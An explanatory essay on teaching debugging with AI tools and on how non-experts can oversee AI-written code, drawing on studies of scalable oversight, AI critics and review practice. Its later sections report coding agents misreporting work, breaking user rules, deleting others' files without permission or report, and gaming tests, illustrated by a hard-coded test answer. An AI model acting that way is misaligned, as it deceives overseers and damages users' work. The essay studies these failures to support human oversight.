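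The researchers also found it hard to make GPT-3.5 repair only the fault that the student had explained. It almost always fixed every fault, regardless of its instructions. They reduced this behavior by 70% by making the model first translate the explanation into a specific change to the code.

Nineteen novices took a short test before and after using HypoCompass, with bugs written by people. Their scores rose by 11.7% (p = 0.033), and they finished 13.6% faster (p = 0.003). Scores improved more on questions about explaining a failure (15.8%) than on questions about choosing test cases (6.1%). The study had no comparison group, and the whole session took an hour, so some of the improvement may come from having just taken a similar test.

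Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues presented the chat assistant LeetCoach in *How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?* at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. LeetCoach runs on Gemma 3, a model anyone can download, and is instructed never to provide a full solution, even if the student insists. It is meant to ask guiding questions and discuss why an approach might fail. The researchers call this cognitive forcing, a design that makes people think before they get an answer.

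These questions can still reveal much of the diagnosis. In one exchange, a student's program had to find the balance point of a list, where the numbers on each side have the same sum. It failed on [2, 1, −1]. LeetCoach asked whether negative numbers were causing trouble, and whether the program could handle a balance point at the beginning or end. In this list the balance point is the first number, because nothing comes before it and the other two cancel out. The second question therefore comes close to naming the likely cause, so the student still has to test a hypothesis, but one the assistant supplied.

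Nine novices and ten advanced students solved three problems on the same topic, with about ten minutes for each. They had the chat assistant only for the second. The researchers measured progress with a normalised change, c, where each score is the share of tests that a program passes:

c = (after − before) / (1 − before), if the score rises

c = (after − before) / before, if it falls

A student who goes from 40% to 70% gets 0.5, or half of the possible improvement. One who drops from 80% to 60% gets −0.25.

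Novices averaged 0.06 and advanced students −0.03 with the assistant, so it made little immediate difference. On the third problem, without the assistant, the novices nearly caught up with the advanced students, who improved less because they were already doing well. Tran-Le and colleagues interpret this as a delayed benefit of having to think. But the gains were not statistically significant, and the study had no comparison group. Students might have done better on a third problem about the same topic anyway, and the second problem was deliberately harder than the first.

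Both groups also ran their code fewer times before submitting the last problem. This may reflect more efficient debugging, as the researchers conclude, but it could also mean that students had stopped checking their code.

A teacher can get similar behaviour from an ordinary model with a suitable prompt. In *Learning, Not Just Coding*, Sapoglu and Mohamed (2026) gave the same model the request "My loop is crashing at the end. Fix the code for me" under two sets of instructions. It returned a corrected loop under ordinary instructions, but under theirs it returned a debugging exercise, which was to trace the loop variable and compare its final value with the valid positions in the list. The comparison shows that instructions can change the response to a fix request in this way, but no students took part, so it doesn't show whether they would do the exercise.

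### Finding the faulty line

Tools that help novices locate a fault usually do some of the searching. The students in Katz and Anderson's experiments could usually fix a fault once they had found it, so a tool that highlights the right line may do the hardest part for them.

In *Designing for Novice Debuggers*, Kurniawan, Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested CodeHinter, an extension for a popular code editor. An earlier version, called SID, automatically inserted breakpoints, markers where a program pauses so the user can inspect its values. CodeHinter suggests print statements instead, because the researchers expected novices to find them simpler. It can also highlight up to three suspicious lines, offer a quiz with one correct fix and two wrong ones, or open a website that shows a program running step by step. Users click a separate button to see the corrected code.

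CodeHinter chooses the suspicious lines using spectrum-based fault localisation, which compares the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing tests and gives a higher score to lines that run mostly in failing ones. This works well when a fault is in a branch that only some inputs reach, but it can't help with `passing_mean` and the three lists from the worked example. The function passes for `[60, 80]` and fails for `[40, 60, 80]` and `[50, 60]`, but every line runs in all three cases, so all the lines get the same score. Printing the count would be far more useful for this bug.

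Kurniawan and colleagues had ten undergraduates each debug one program with CodeHinter and another with SID's breakpoints. Line highlighting was the most popular of the four helpers. The researchers had asked students to look at the solution only if they were still stuck after 15 minutes. Six of the ten clicked the solution button, though some may have done so to check their own answer. Some of the more experienced students preferred breakpoints, so the researchers recommend offering both. They didn't test whether anyone became better at debugging.

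Program slicing is another way to narrow the search. A backward slice contains the lines that can affect a particular value, and a forward slice contains the lines that a particular line can affect. These are some slices of the original eight-line `passing_mean`, leaving out the line that names the function:

| Starting point | Direction | Lines in the slice |
|---|---|---|
| `total`, in the last line | Backward | `total = 0`, the `for` line, the `if` line, `total = total + score` |
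| `count`, in the last line | Backward | `count = 0`, the `for` line, `count = count + 1` |
| The `if` line | Forward | `total = total + score`, the `return` line |

A student who has printed the count and seen a 3 needs only the second row, which leaves three lines to check. The `if` is missing from that slice, which shows that the count doesn't depend on the cutoff when it should. But slicing helps only if the student knows where to start, because a backward slice from the function's final result contains the whole function.

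Artser, Karol and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Debugging Skills with AI-Powered Assistance*, use slicing in a tool from the software company JetBrains and the university ETH Zurich. It works on Kotlin, a language related to Java, and starts from a repair instead of a wrong value:

1. When a test fails, the tool looks for a similar but correct solution from an earlier student. If it finds none, GPT-4o writes several.
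2. It compares the correct solution with the student's program to see which lines need to change.
3. It slices forward and backward from those lines.
4. It uses fixed rules to reduce the results to a few useful places, such as just before and after a variable changes, and suggests breakpoints there.

Students see the breakpoints and a hint for each one, but not the corrected program. They still have to run the program, look at the values and decide what is wrong, although some hints explain why the error occurs.

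Two of the researchers marked suitable breakpoints in 32 programs. Of the tool's suggestions, 90% matched theirs, and it found 70% of the places they had marked. But this test gave the tool a corrected program for each case. In normal use, the tool relies on a repair by GPT-4o, which another model approves if it predicts that the repair will pass the failed test. In a separate evaluation, about 30% of the approved repairs did not pass. Some students could therefore get breakpoints that point towards a bad repair.

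In a 90-minute trial, only 8 of 20 students used the tool, probably because many didn't know Kotlin well enough to get past syntax errors. Artser and colleagues say they could not assess whether the tool helped students learn.

An older experiment shows why learning needs to be tested. In *Effects of Hints on Debugging Scratch Programs* (2021), trainee primary school teachers debugged programs in Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners. Hints about common bug patterns reduced the average time from 8.66 to 5.24 minutes and led to 34% more correct solutions, but the experiment found no significant evidence that the hints increased or reduced learning.

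### Practice in noticing and checking

*BugSpotter* (Pădurean, Denny and Singla, 2024) uses a language model to generate faulty versions of a function, then runs tests to make sure they fail. Students see the task description and the faulty code, and have to prove that the code is wrong by supplying an input, the wrong output the code will produce, and the right output.

This would suit the half-repaired `passing_mean`, which counts correctly but still uses `>`. With a cutoff of 50, BugSpotter's rules would give these results:

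| Scores | Student's prediction of the faulty output | Student's correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 80 | 70 | 70 | Rejected, because the input doesn't expose the fault |
| 50, 60 | 30 | 55 | Rejected, because the function returns 60 |
| 50, 60 | 60 | 55 | Accepted |

To get the last row right, a student has to understand both the assignment and the code, and can't rely on a lucky edit. The exercise is still easier than noticing a failure unprompted, because the student knows from the start that there is a fault and doesn't have to repair it.

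The researchers gave three of these exercises to 741 students near the end of a first C course. Success rates on the generated exercises were 67%, 41% and 39%. One of the harder problems asked for the average rainfall from a list with some invalid values, and its faulty code could divide by zero if no value was valid. The assignment for `passing_mean` has the same gap.

Students did about as well on the generated exercises as on an instructor's, so teachers could probably produce this kind of practice with little effort. But the researchers had hand-picked the best generated exercises, and they didn't test whether the practice improved students' debugging.

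Planting faults in an assistant's code makes checking part of ordinary programming. Pădurean and colleagues did this in the Auckland lab because good models create a problem for teachers, since students have little reason to read code that always works. When students tried to repair the planted faults, they fixed most of them with small edits. Teachers who use this method should also give students the warning used in the lab, because secretly making an assistant worse would be a poor way to teach them when to trust one.

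Because the platform showed them a failing test, students got little practice in noticing faults. A teacher could combine planted faults with BugSpotter's approach by hiding the test results until the student has submitted a failing test case of their own. Some of the code should also be correct, so that students don't learn to assume there is always a fault.

### Teaching a procedure

A teacher can also teach debugging directly, without AI. Michaeli and Romeike (2019), in *Improving Debugging Skills in the Classroom*, spent about ten minutes teaching a class of 15- and 16-year-olds a procedure shown on a poster. Pupils were to deal first with errors that stop the program from compiling, then with crashes, then with wrong results. For each error, they were to form a hypothesis, test it, refine it if necessary, and undo any change that didn't help.

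The instruction to undo failed changes is particularly useful for beginners. Nearly all the pupils in Gale and Sentance's study added new errors while trying to fix old ones.

A second class with the same regular teacher spent the time on more debugging exercises instead. Afterwards, the 13 pupils who had learned the procedure fixed a median of four out of nine errors, compared with two for the 15 in the other class (p = 0.049). Confidence started at 2.25 in both classes, on a scale from 0 to 4, and rose to 2.75 in the class that learned the procedure and 2.50 in the other.

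This result is good for ten minutes of teaching, but fragile. The researchers compared two existing classes instead of assigning pupils at random. The first class may already have been somewhat better at debugging, since a non-significant difference between such small groups (p = 0.191) doesn't show that they were equal. Pupils took the final test in the same lesson, with the poster still on the wall and a reminder to use the procedure. Michaeli and Romeike also cite a university course by Böttcher and colleagues in which most students soon went back to "poking around" after learning a systematic method.

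Students may drop a procedure because they don't know how to apply it to the code in front of them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving four groups of 11 students different amounts of detail. In each session, students practised on one program with their group's instructions, learned where its fault was, and then searched a different program without instructions. Adapted to `passing_mean`, the instructions might read as follows:

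| Type of instruction | Example | Found the fault in the final session |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 38% |
| Abstract | Get an overview of the program | 44% |
| Concrete | Start where the program starts, and note which parts change which values | 44% |
| Context-specific | Start at `passing_mean`, then follow `count` through the loop and note which scores increase it | 80% |

The context-specific group was also faster, taking about 14 minutes in the final session, compared with 22 to 31 for the others. The students had to find these faults without instructions, in programs they hadn't practised on, so they had evidently learned something transferable. One participant said the abstract guidelines described a typical procedure but had nothing to do with the actual code.

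Zhang and colleagues present the final session, held three weeks after the fourth, as a test of retention. But students practised with their instructions again in that session, just before the test, so the 80% shows that the advantage lasted through a break and a refresher, not that students remembered the method unaided for three weeks. The differences in the final session were also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With about ten students in each group, one student changes a group's result by about ten percentage points.

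Abstract debugging advice seems to be of little use to beginners without a worked example. Writing an example for every program used to take teachers a lot of time, but a current model could draft them in minutes. That would be a good use of AI in a debugging course, because students would still look for the bug themselves in the next program.

### Learning from a tool and liking it

Most of the tool studies asked students for their opinions, and fewer tested what they could do afterwards.

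| Tool or method | Test of unaided debugging | Students' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| HypoCompass | Better than before, with no comparison group | 6.0 out of 7 for both fun and engagement |
| LeetCoach | No significant gain, with no comparison group | Above 5 out of 7 for engagement |
| CodeHinter | None | 75 out of 100 for usability, compared with 65 for SID in an earlier study |
| JetBrains and ETH Zurich tool | Learning not assessed | 3.13 out of 5 for the breakpoints and 3.25 for the explanations |
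| BugSpotter | None | Not reported |
| Planted faults | None | Many described useful practice in reviewing and debugging code |
| Context-specific instruction | Better than other instruction, in small groups | An average of 3.8 out of 5 for satisfaction |

Students' opinions of a tool help predict whether they will use it, but are a poor measure of how much it teaches them. Advanced students rated LeetCoach's help higher than novices did, although they had less to gain from it. CodeHinter's most popular helper pointed to suspicious lines, which probably also saved students the most work. One participant said they would use the quiz only if desperate to solve a problem in time, and added that "in that situation I wouldn't want to be quizzed".

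A course that chose its tools by student ratings could easily end up with the ones that do most of the debugging for students. This isn't inevitable, since the group given context-specific instructions liked its lessons most and also found the most faults.

### When students ask for the full solution

Withholding answers works only if students accept it. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025) studied 885 students in a first C course who did one writing task and two debugging tasks in late 2024 with an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. The assistant was instructed not to give any code, but students could switch off these guardrails without penalty by pressing a "See Solution" button.

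Half of the students never pressed the button, and 14% used it for all three tasks. Those who used it every time averaged 66 on supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never did. This difference doesn't show that looking at solutions lowered their marks, because one lab is very unlikely to have that effect and weaker students had more reason to look.

| Task | Students who asked for the solution |
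|---|---|
| Write a function that checks whether a number is prime | 39% |
| Debug a function that looks for repeated values | 17% |
| Debug a function that adds up the values around a position in a grid | 38% |

The first debugging task required students to correct a loop that started one position too early, while the second required them to add checks to stop the code from reading past the edge of the grid. One student asked for the solution to the second because they weren't sure how to write the checks. Some students may therefore want the full solution because they can't write the repair, even if they understand the failure. An assistant that refuses all code treats them the same as students who haven't tried to diagnose anything.

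Some students said they asked for solutions because they were short of time. Others wanted to check their own answer, were curious, or admitted to being lazy. In the lowest quarter of the class, 52% of requests for solutions came on the last day, but so did 52% of all code submissions. Among students who started after the first day, about half used the button whichever day they started, compared with 35% of those who started on the first day. Starting late therefore doesn't seem to explain who asked for solutions, though deadlines may still have affected individual students.

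The comparison also put the restricted assistant at somewhat of a disadvantage. It didn't receive the task description, so students had to explain the task themselves, while the "See Solution" button sent the description automatically. The instructions for the first task also told students to begin by asking the assistant to write the function, which it would refuse to do. Some students may have pressed the button because the restricted help was poor rather than to avoid thinking.

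Kapoor and colleagues made the guardrails optional because students might otherwise switch to ChatGPT, where teachers can't see what they ask. This is plausible, but the study didn't measure it. Students had a week to do the lab at home, and some may have used other tools anyway. Some participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilots used AI when they weren't supposed to, but that doesn't show how many students switch tools because of restrictions. A course could test this by randomly assigning students an assistant with or without a solution button, then comparing how often large blocks of code that the assistant didn't write appear in each group's work.

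Students are probably most likely to bypass a restricted tool on graded homework. Any current assistant can answer a BugSpotter exercise or repair a planted fault within seconds, so a student who only wants the marks has no reason to use the restricted tool. Restrictions are more useful to students who want to learn but find an easy answer tempting. One user of the Auckland-style "See Solution" feature asked the teachers, "don't give us the option to be lazy."

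Kapoor and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the assistant reveals the solution only after a student has been stuck for a while, but a student can wait without diagnosing anything. For a debugging task, the assistant could instead ask for a failing input, the expected result and a guess at the cause. A student who enters 50 and 60, expects 55 and guesses that the function leaves out the 50 has already done most of the diagnosis, so seeing the repair would do little harm.

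## What this means for less-expert people who oversee AI-written code

Outside a course, nobody withholds the repaired code to make people think. A shop owner who had a coding agent build a booking system, or a junior developer who approves agents' changes, gets finished code and has to decide whether it is acceptable, even though the agent is often better at coding than they are.

Here is the worry about such overseers, written out as an argument:

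1. Overseeing code requires noticing failures, explaining them and locating faults.
2. People who lean on assistants practise these skills less.
3. People who practise them less end up worse at them.
4. So people who lean on assistants will oversee code worse, now and later.

The argument treats two different people as if they were the same. The shop owner was never going to learn to program, so assistants haven't taken any practice away from them, and premises 2 and 3 don't matter in their case. The shop owner lacks the skills today and needs to know how far help can make up for that. The junior developer might have become an expert after years of debugging, and now perhaps won't.

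### How much debugging an overseer has to do

Premise 1 is too strong. An overseer who sees `passing_mean` return 60 for the scores 50 and 60, with a cutoff of 50, can reject the result without knowing any Python. The agent can then look for the faulty line. Current models nearly always find it in short programs that come with a complete description. Noticing the failure is much harder to delegate to the agent, because it depends on knowing what the program is for.

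Premise 2 has reasonable support, since novices who send fix requests often leave the diagnosis to the assistant. Premise 3 has less support, because the best evidence that debugging knowledge suffers is Shen and Tamkin's experiment, whose participants were mostly experienced programmers learning one library. Nobody seems to have followed first-year students into jobs where they approve agents' code, so applying classroom results to those jobs is an extrapolation. It gets weaker the less the job resembles a short exercise with a known answer.

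People can also oversee AI-written code badly for reasons other than weak debugging skills. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) summarises research that separates skill decay from automation bias and from complacency (paying less attention while monitoring an AI). Someone who debugs very well may still approve a change without checking it.

Professionals can become less-expert overseers by taking on unfamiliar work. In August 2026, for *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Of the 331 answers, 36.9% described work that had been out of reach or impractical. The researchers warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge, but the survey didn't test anyone's judgement.

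### Non-experts with an unreliable helper

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) study scalable oversight, the general problem of supervising systems that may outperform the supervisor at most of the relevant skills.

Methods for overseeing an AI system are hard to test when nobody can judge the system's work, because nobody can tell whether the method succeeded. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task that the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts check the result only at the end.

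The experiment was a simplified version that used answer keys in place of the experts. One set of 100 questions came mostly from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Another set was about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, not enough to read the whole story. They could chat with an Anthropic model from 2022 that often made mistakes.

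| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, by earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who used the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they had without it, but well below the experts. Some improved their scores by asking the model about individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't sway them, or by restarting the conversation and asking about each option separately. For questions about stories, they asked the model for a quote and looked it up in the story. Quotes are especially useful because a reader can check them without trusting the model.

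The model also raised people's average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%, close to the 75.4% they got right. But when the participants' combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was still wrong 19% of the time on the exam questions and 12% on the stories. Participants sometimes believed false claims that sounded plausible because they didn't know enough to check them.

The study counted only four people's answers for each set of questions, after the researchers removed the best participant from each group for outperforming the model unaided. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which taught them which tactics worked. Someone overseeing code doesn't get that feedback and also has to come up with the questions.

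*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to vibe coding. In the study, the non-expert can neither fully specify the software nor reliably verify it, and an expert who didn't help make it evaluates the result. The shop owner is in the same position as the non-expert but has no expert to evaluate the software.

### Security faults that ordinary use doesn't show

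Insecure code is hard for non-experts to spot because it usually works. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex wrote less secure code than those without it, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant less and worked harder on their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

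One of the tasks was to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. Here is a simplified version of a common mistake:

```python
def safe_open(path):
    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise ValueError("Not allowed")
    return open(full)
```

The function opens `/safedir/notes.txt` and refuses `/home/notes.txt`, so an overseer who tries both will be satisfied. But it also wrongly opens `/safedir_old/passwords.txt`, because that path starts with `/safedir` too. To find this fault by testing, a person has to think of the paths an attacker would try.

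Another early experiment found a smaller problem. In *Lost at C*, student programmers wrote low-level C code, and those with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. Both experiments used models that are now very old, so neither gives a useful estimate of how insecure code from current models is. The misplaced confidence is more likely to persist, since a security fault doesn't cause a failure that the user would notice.

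### AI critics

An overseer who can't spot such a fault can ask a second model to look for it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to write code reviews. When given an answer to the `/safedir` task that contained this mistake, CriticGPT pointed out that a user could get around the check with a similarly named folder.

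To train and test CriticGPT, paid reviewers planted and described subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code. The researchers asked them to make sure that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, so the bugs weren't easy for a model. Other reviewers from the same pool then searched for the bugs. They had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review, yet CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers caught fewer mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the libraries involved.

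CriticGPT's main weakness was reporting bugs that didn't exist. Experienced reviewers who started from its comments wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. They managed this partly by deleting comments, which requires judging whether a comment is correct. A beginner might delete the wrong ones, so the benefit for experienced reviewers is not good evidence of a benefit for novices.

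A false bug report does less harm if the overseer can test it. Suppose a critic makes three comments on the version of `passing_mean` that still uses `>`, with a cutoff of 50:

| Critic's comment | What an overseer can do without reading code |
|---|---|
| "It leaves out scores equal to the cutoff. For 50 and 60 it returns 60." | Run it, get 60, and check the assignment, which calls for 55 |
| "It ignores repeated scores. For 60, 60 and 90 it returns 75." | Run it, get 70, and dismiss the comment |
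| "The filtering logic is fragile." | Nothing, except ask for an input that goes wrong |

Current models are far better than GPT-4 at finding bugs, and AI critics have presumably improved with them. Newer research looks at whether AI judges can also catch agents that cheat, for instance by writing the expected test answers into the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that an AI judge was highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous, while extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. But *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable.

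AI reviewers don't necessarily save people work, either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) studied software projects that adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Afterwards, their maintainers reviewed about 10% more proposed changes and dealt with about 14% more comments on each.

### The case for reading less code

Most people who depend on software have never read any of its code. They rely on tests, other people's reviews and complaints when something breaks. If models write good code, and other models test and review it, it may matter very little that an overseer can't find a faulty line.

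The best evidence for this view comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and their pull requests (proposed code changes). The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that increase may have had other causes, and the paper's main estimate of AI's effect is a gain of about 46%.

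Over the same period, the share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that the drop in human review didn't let through much more bad code. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix in the next two weeks than with a new feature.

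He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. It seriously weakens the expectation that AI-written code would cause obvious trouble as soon as people stopped reading all of it. But the company's overseers were professionals, and at least one of them still reviewed two thirds of the changes, so the study can't show how a company of novices would have done.

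### What a revert rate can miss

Developers revert a change only if somebody notices the fault and decides to undo it. As a rough model:

share reverted = share with a serious fault × chance that someone notices × chance that they revert it

These made-up numbers show how quality could fall without changing the result:

| | Changes with a serious fault | Chance that someone notices | Chance that they revert it | Share reverted |
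|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 80% | 50% | 0.8% |
| After | 4% | 40% | 50% | 0.8% |

He and colleagues didn't measure the first two quantities, and they say that their measures miss defects, incidents and problems with maintaining the code. There is some reason to suspect that reviewers noticed less. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. On the other hand, customers notice failures too, and a fault that nobody has run into after several months may not be very important. (Security faults are the exception, because the first person to notice one may be an attacker.)

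When developers make more changes and the same share are bad, the number of bad changes also rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. The extra fixes could be for bugs in new AI-written code or for old bugs that developers finally had time to fix, and the data don't show which.

Human review has also declined elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in the code changes it analysed, human reviewers' comments per line had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted changes people had made with AI in open-source projects received no outside comment or review. Among these changes, contributors who owned little of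 a project's code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. Their changes may have been smaller or safer, but if not, the people less able to judge an AI's code were also getting less help with it.

### When an AI author and an AI reviewer disagree

Overseers who have an AI reviewer read the code for them must instead judge between two models' reports. For example, the model that wrote the code may report that it is finished while the reviewer reports a bug. Asking a third model only gives the overseer another opinion to weigh.

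This gets harder as authors improve. Suppose a reviewer flags 90% of faulty changes, but also 5% of correct ones. For 1,000 changes:

| Share of changes that are faulty | Faulty changes flagged | Correct changes flagged | Share of warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The reviewer is equally good in both rows, but in the second, nearly three out of four warnings are false. An overseer who can't tell false warnings from real ones will either waste a lot of time on correct code or learn to ignore all the warnings. Asking for an input that makes the code fail also helps here, because the overseer only has to run the program and judge the result.

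Agreement between the two AIs can also mislead the overseer. If both receive the instruction "average the passing scores", both may assume that a score equal to the cutoff doesn't pass. The AI writing the code uses `>`, the AI reviewing it approves, and the overseer gets two opinions based on the same assumption.

### How agents depart from what users want

In a study from May 2026, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for such misunderstandings in 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. They counted a problem only if the user visibly objected to something the agent had done. GPT-5.4 found and labelled 16,118 of these episodes, and two researchers who checked 200 judged 93% of them genuine. An episode could have several labels:

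| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule that the user had stated | 38.3% |
| Misread what the user wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Did more than the user had asked for | 10.2% |
| Ran a command or tool incorrectly | 2.9% |

An overseer needs little programming knowledge to notice many of the more common problems. Someone who asked for a list split into pages and got one that scrolls forever can see the difference. In 44% of the episodes where an agent misunderstood what the user wanted, the request had left out something important, so a clearer request might have prevented many of them. Misreported work is more worrying. Agents said that a feature worked or a test had passed, and users then found that this was false.

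However, the ranking partly reflects what people can notice. If an agent wrote a function like `safe_open` and the user never discovered the fault, the episode isn't in the data. A study of less-expert users might find fewer objections because they notice fewer faults, which wouldn't mean that agents served them better.

The logs showed a resolution for only 9.3% of the episodes. In 91.5% of those, the agent corrected the problem after the user pushed back, while in 3% it corrected itself. Users were therefore doing a lot of correcting, but these figures don't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes, because a problem that an agent fixed before the user objected wasn't counted as an episode.

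In about 90% of the episodes, the user only lost trust and had to do extra work. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, mostly after an agent acted without permission, such as by deleting work the user hadn't yet saved to the project's history. Tang and colleagues argue that the damage stays small because developers step in early, and that this protection will weaken as agents work for longer unsupervised. It would presumably also be weaker if the overseer didn't know when to step in, although the study didn't compare experts with novices.

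Problems became less frequent per message between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken rules and misreported work made up a growing share of the remaining problems, while the share from faulty code shrank.

### Agents that cheat

Some false reports of success go beyond a careless mistake, because the agent has found a way to satisfy the check without doing the work. Suppose the only test for the assistant's two-line `passing_mean` uses the scores 40, 60 and 80:

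```python
def passing_mean(scores, cutoff):
    if scores == [40, 60, 80]:
        return 70
    passing = [s for s in scores if s > cutoff]
    return sum(passing) / len(scores)
```

The test now passes, though both original faults remain. Reading the code would expose the trick at once, but so would trying 41, 60 and 80 with a cutoff of 50, which should also give 70 but gives 46.7.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was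 still using and did not report this.

The last column below gives the chance of at least one cheat in 20 tasks, assuming each task carries the model's average risk and the runs are independent. The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of at least one cheat in 20 tasks |
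|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Over 99% |

Gray Swan wrote these scenarios to catch cheating, so models may have fewer opportunities to cheat in everyday work and may do it less often. Models still differ enough that choosing which one to use is one of the most useful things a less-expert overseer can do, even if they can't read code.

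The instructions given to agents also matter. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six leading models and told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated. Agents also copied each other, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. An overseer with several agents on one project should therefore reject cheats and also keep the rejected versions out of the record that the other agents see.

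### If fewer people learn to debug

Most of today's experienced reviewers learned to debug before AI assistants could do it for them. A student who starts programming in 2026 may become a senior reviewer in the mid-2030s with far less debugging practice. Over time, reviewers as a group could lose their judgement too gradually for the loss to be obvious in any single year.

The effect on people who oversee AI-written code depends on several things nobody has measured. Students who let AI diagnose some of their bugs may still diagnose enough themselves to learn. They may also learn by overseeing, since rejecting bad repairs gives them some practice. And AI reviewers in the 2030s may be so reliable that a weaker human reviewer makes little difference. Relying on that last possibility would be rash, because as the systems improve, their abilities further exceed those of the people supervising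 them.

Some people still need to be experts, even if most overseers don't. In a sandwiching experiment, researchers use experts, or answers that came from experts, to check whether the non-experts' method worked. Bowman and colleagues hope to find methods reliable enough to use without experts, but finding them takes people who can tell a correct result from a convincing one. If nobody learned to locate and explain faults unaided, it would be much harder to discover that an AI critic had been missing a whole class of them. This is a good reason for computing degrees to keep teaching unaided debugging, though a weaker reason to require it of every shop owner who wants a booking system.

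### What the overseer has to supply

When an agent does the repair, the overseer's most important contribution is to state what the program is for. "Average all scores at or above the cutoff, and show a message if there are none" settles both points that earlier versions of `passing_mean` got wrong or left open, whereas "Average the passing scores" leaves the agent to guess. People who know the shop or the school can often write such an instruction better than a programmer can. Most will still forget something, so it's worth telling the agent to ask about unclear cases before it starts.

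The overseer also has to choose tests that could reveal a mistake. Students in Geng and colleagues' vibe coding sessions mostly tried common cases. Applying that result to working professionals is another extrapolation, since they have more at stake and may be more careful. It helps to go through the stated requirements and test the point where each one starts to apply, such as a score of exactly 50. The overseer should write down the expected answer before running the program, and should hide at least one of these cases from the agent until it has finished, so that the agent can't build the answer into the code.

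Finally, the overseer can ask for evidence instead of a report that everything works. For a repair, that means a check that fails on the old code and passes on the new, such as trying the scores 50 and 60. The overseer can also ask an AI critic to support its criticism with an input, the program's predicted output, and the correct output.

No one appears to have taught these habits to people who can't program and then measured how well they oversee an agent. The classroom studies suggest that beginners can predict results and repair small faults when they have a failing case, but the exercises were short, and somebody else had usually supplied the case or the warning. Even with these habits, a person who has never heard of an attack won't think to test for it, and may not understand a critic's explanation of it. When code protects other people's files or money, a less-expert overseer's best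 decision may be to get someone who can read it.
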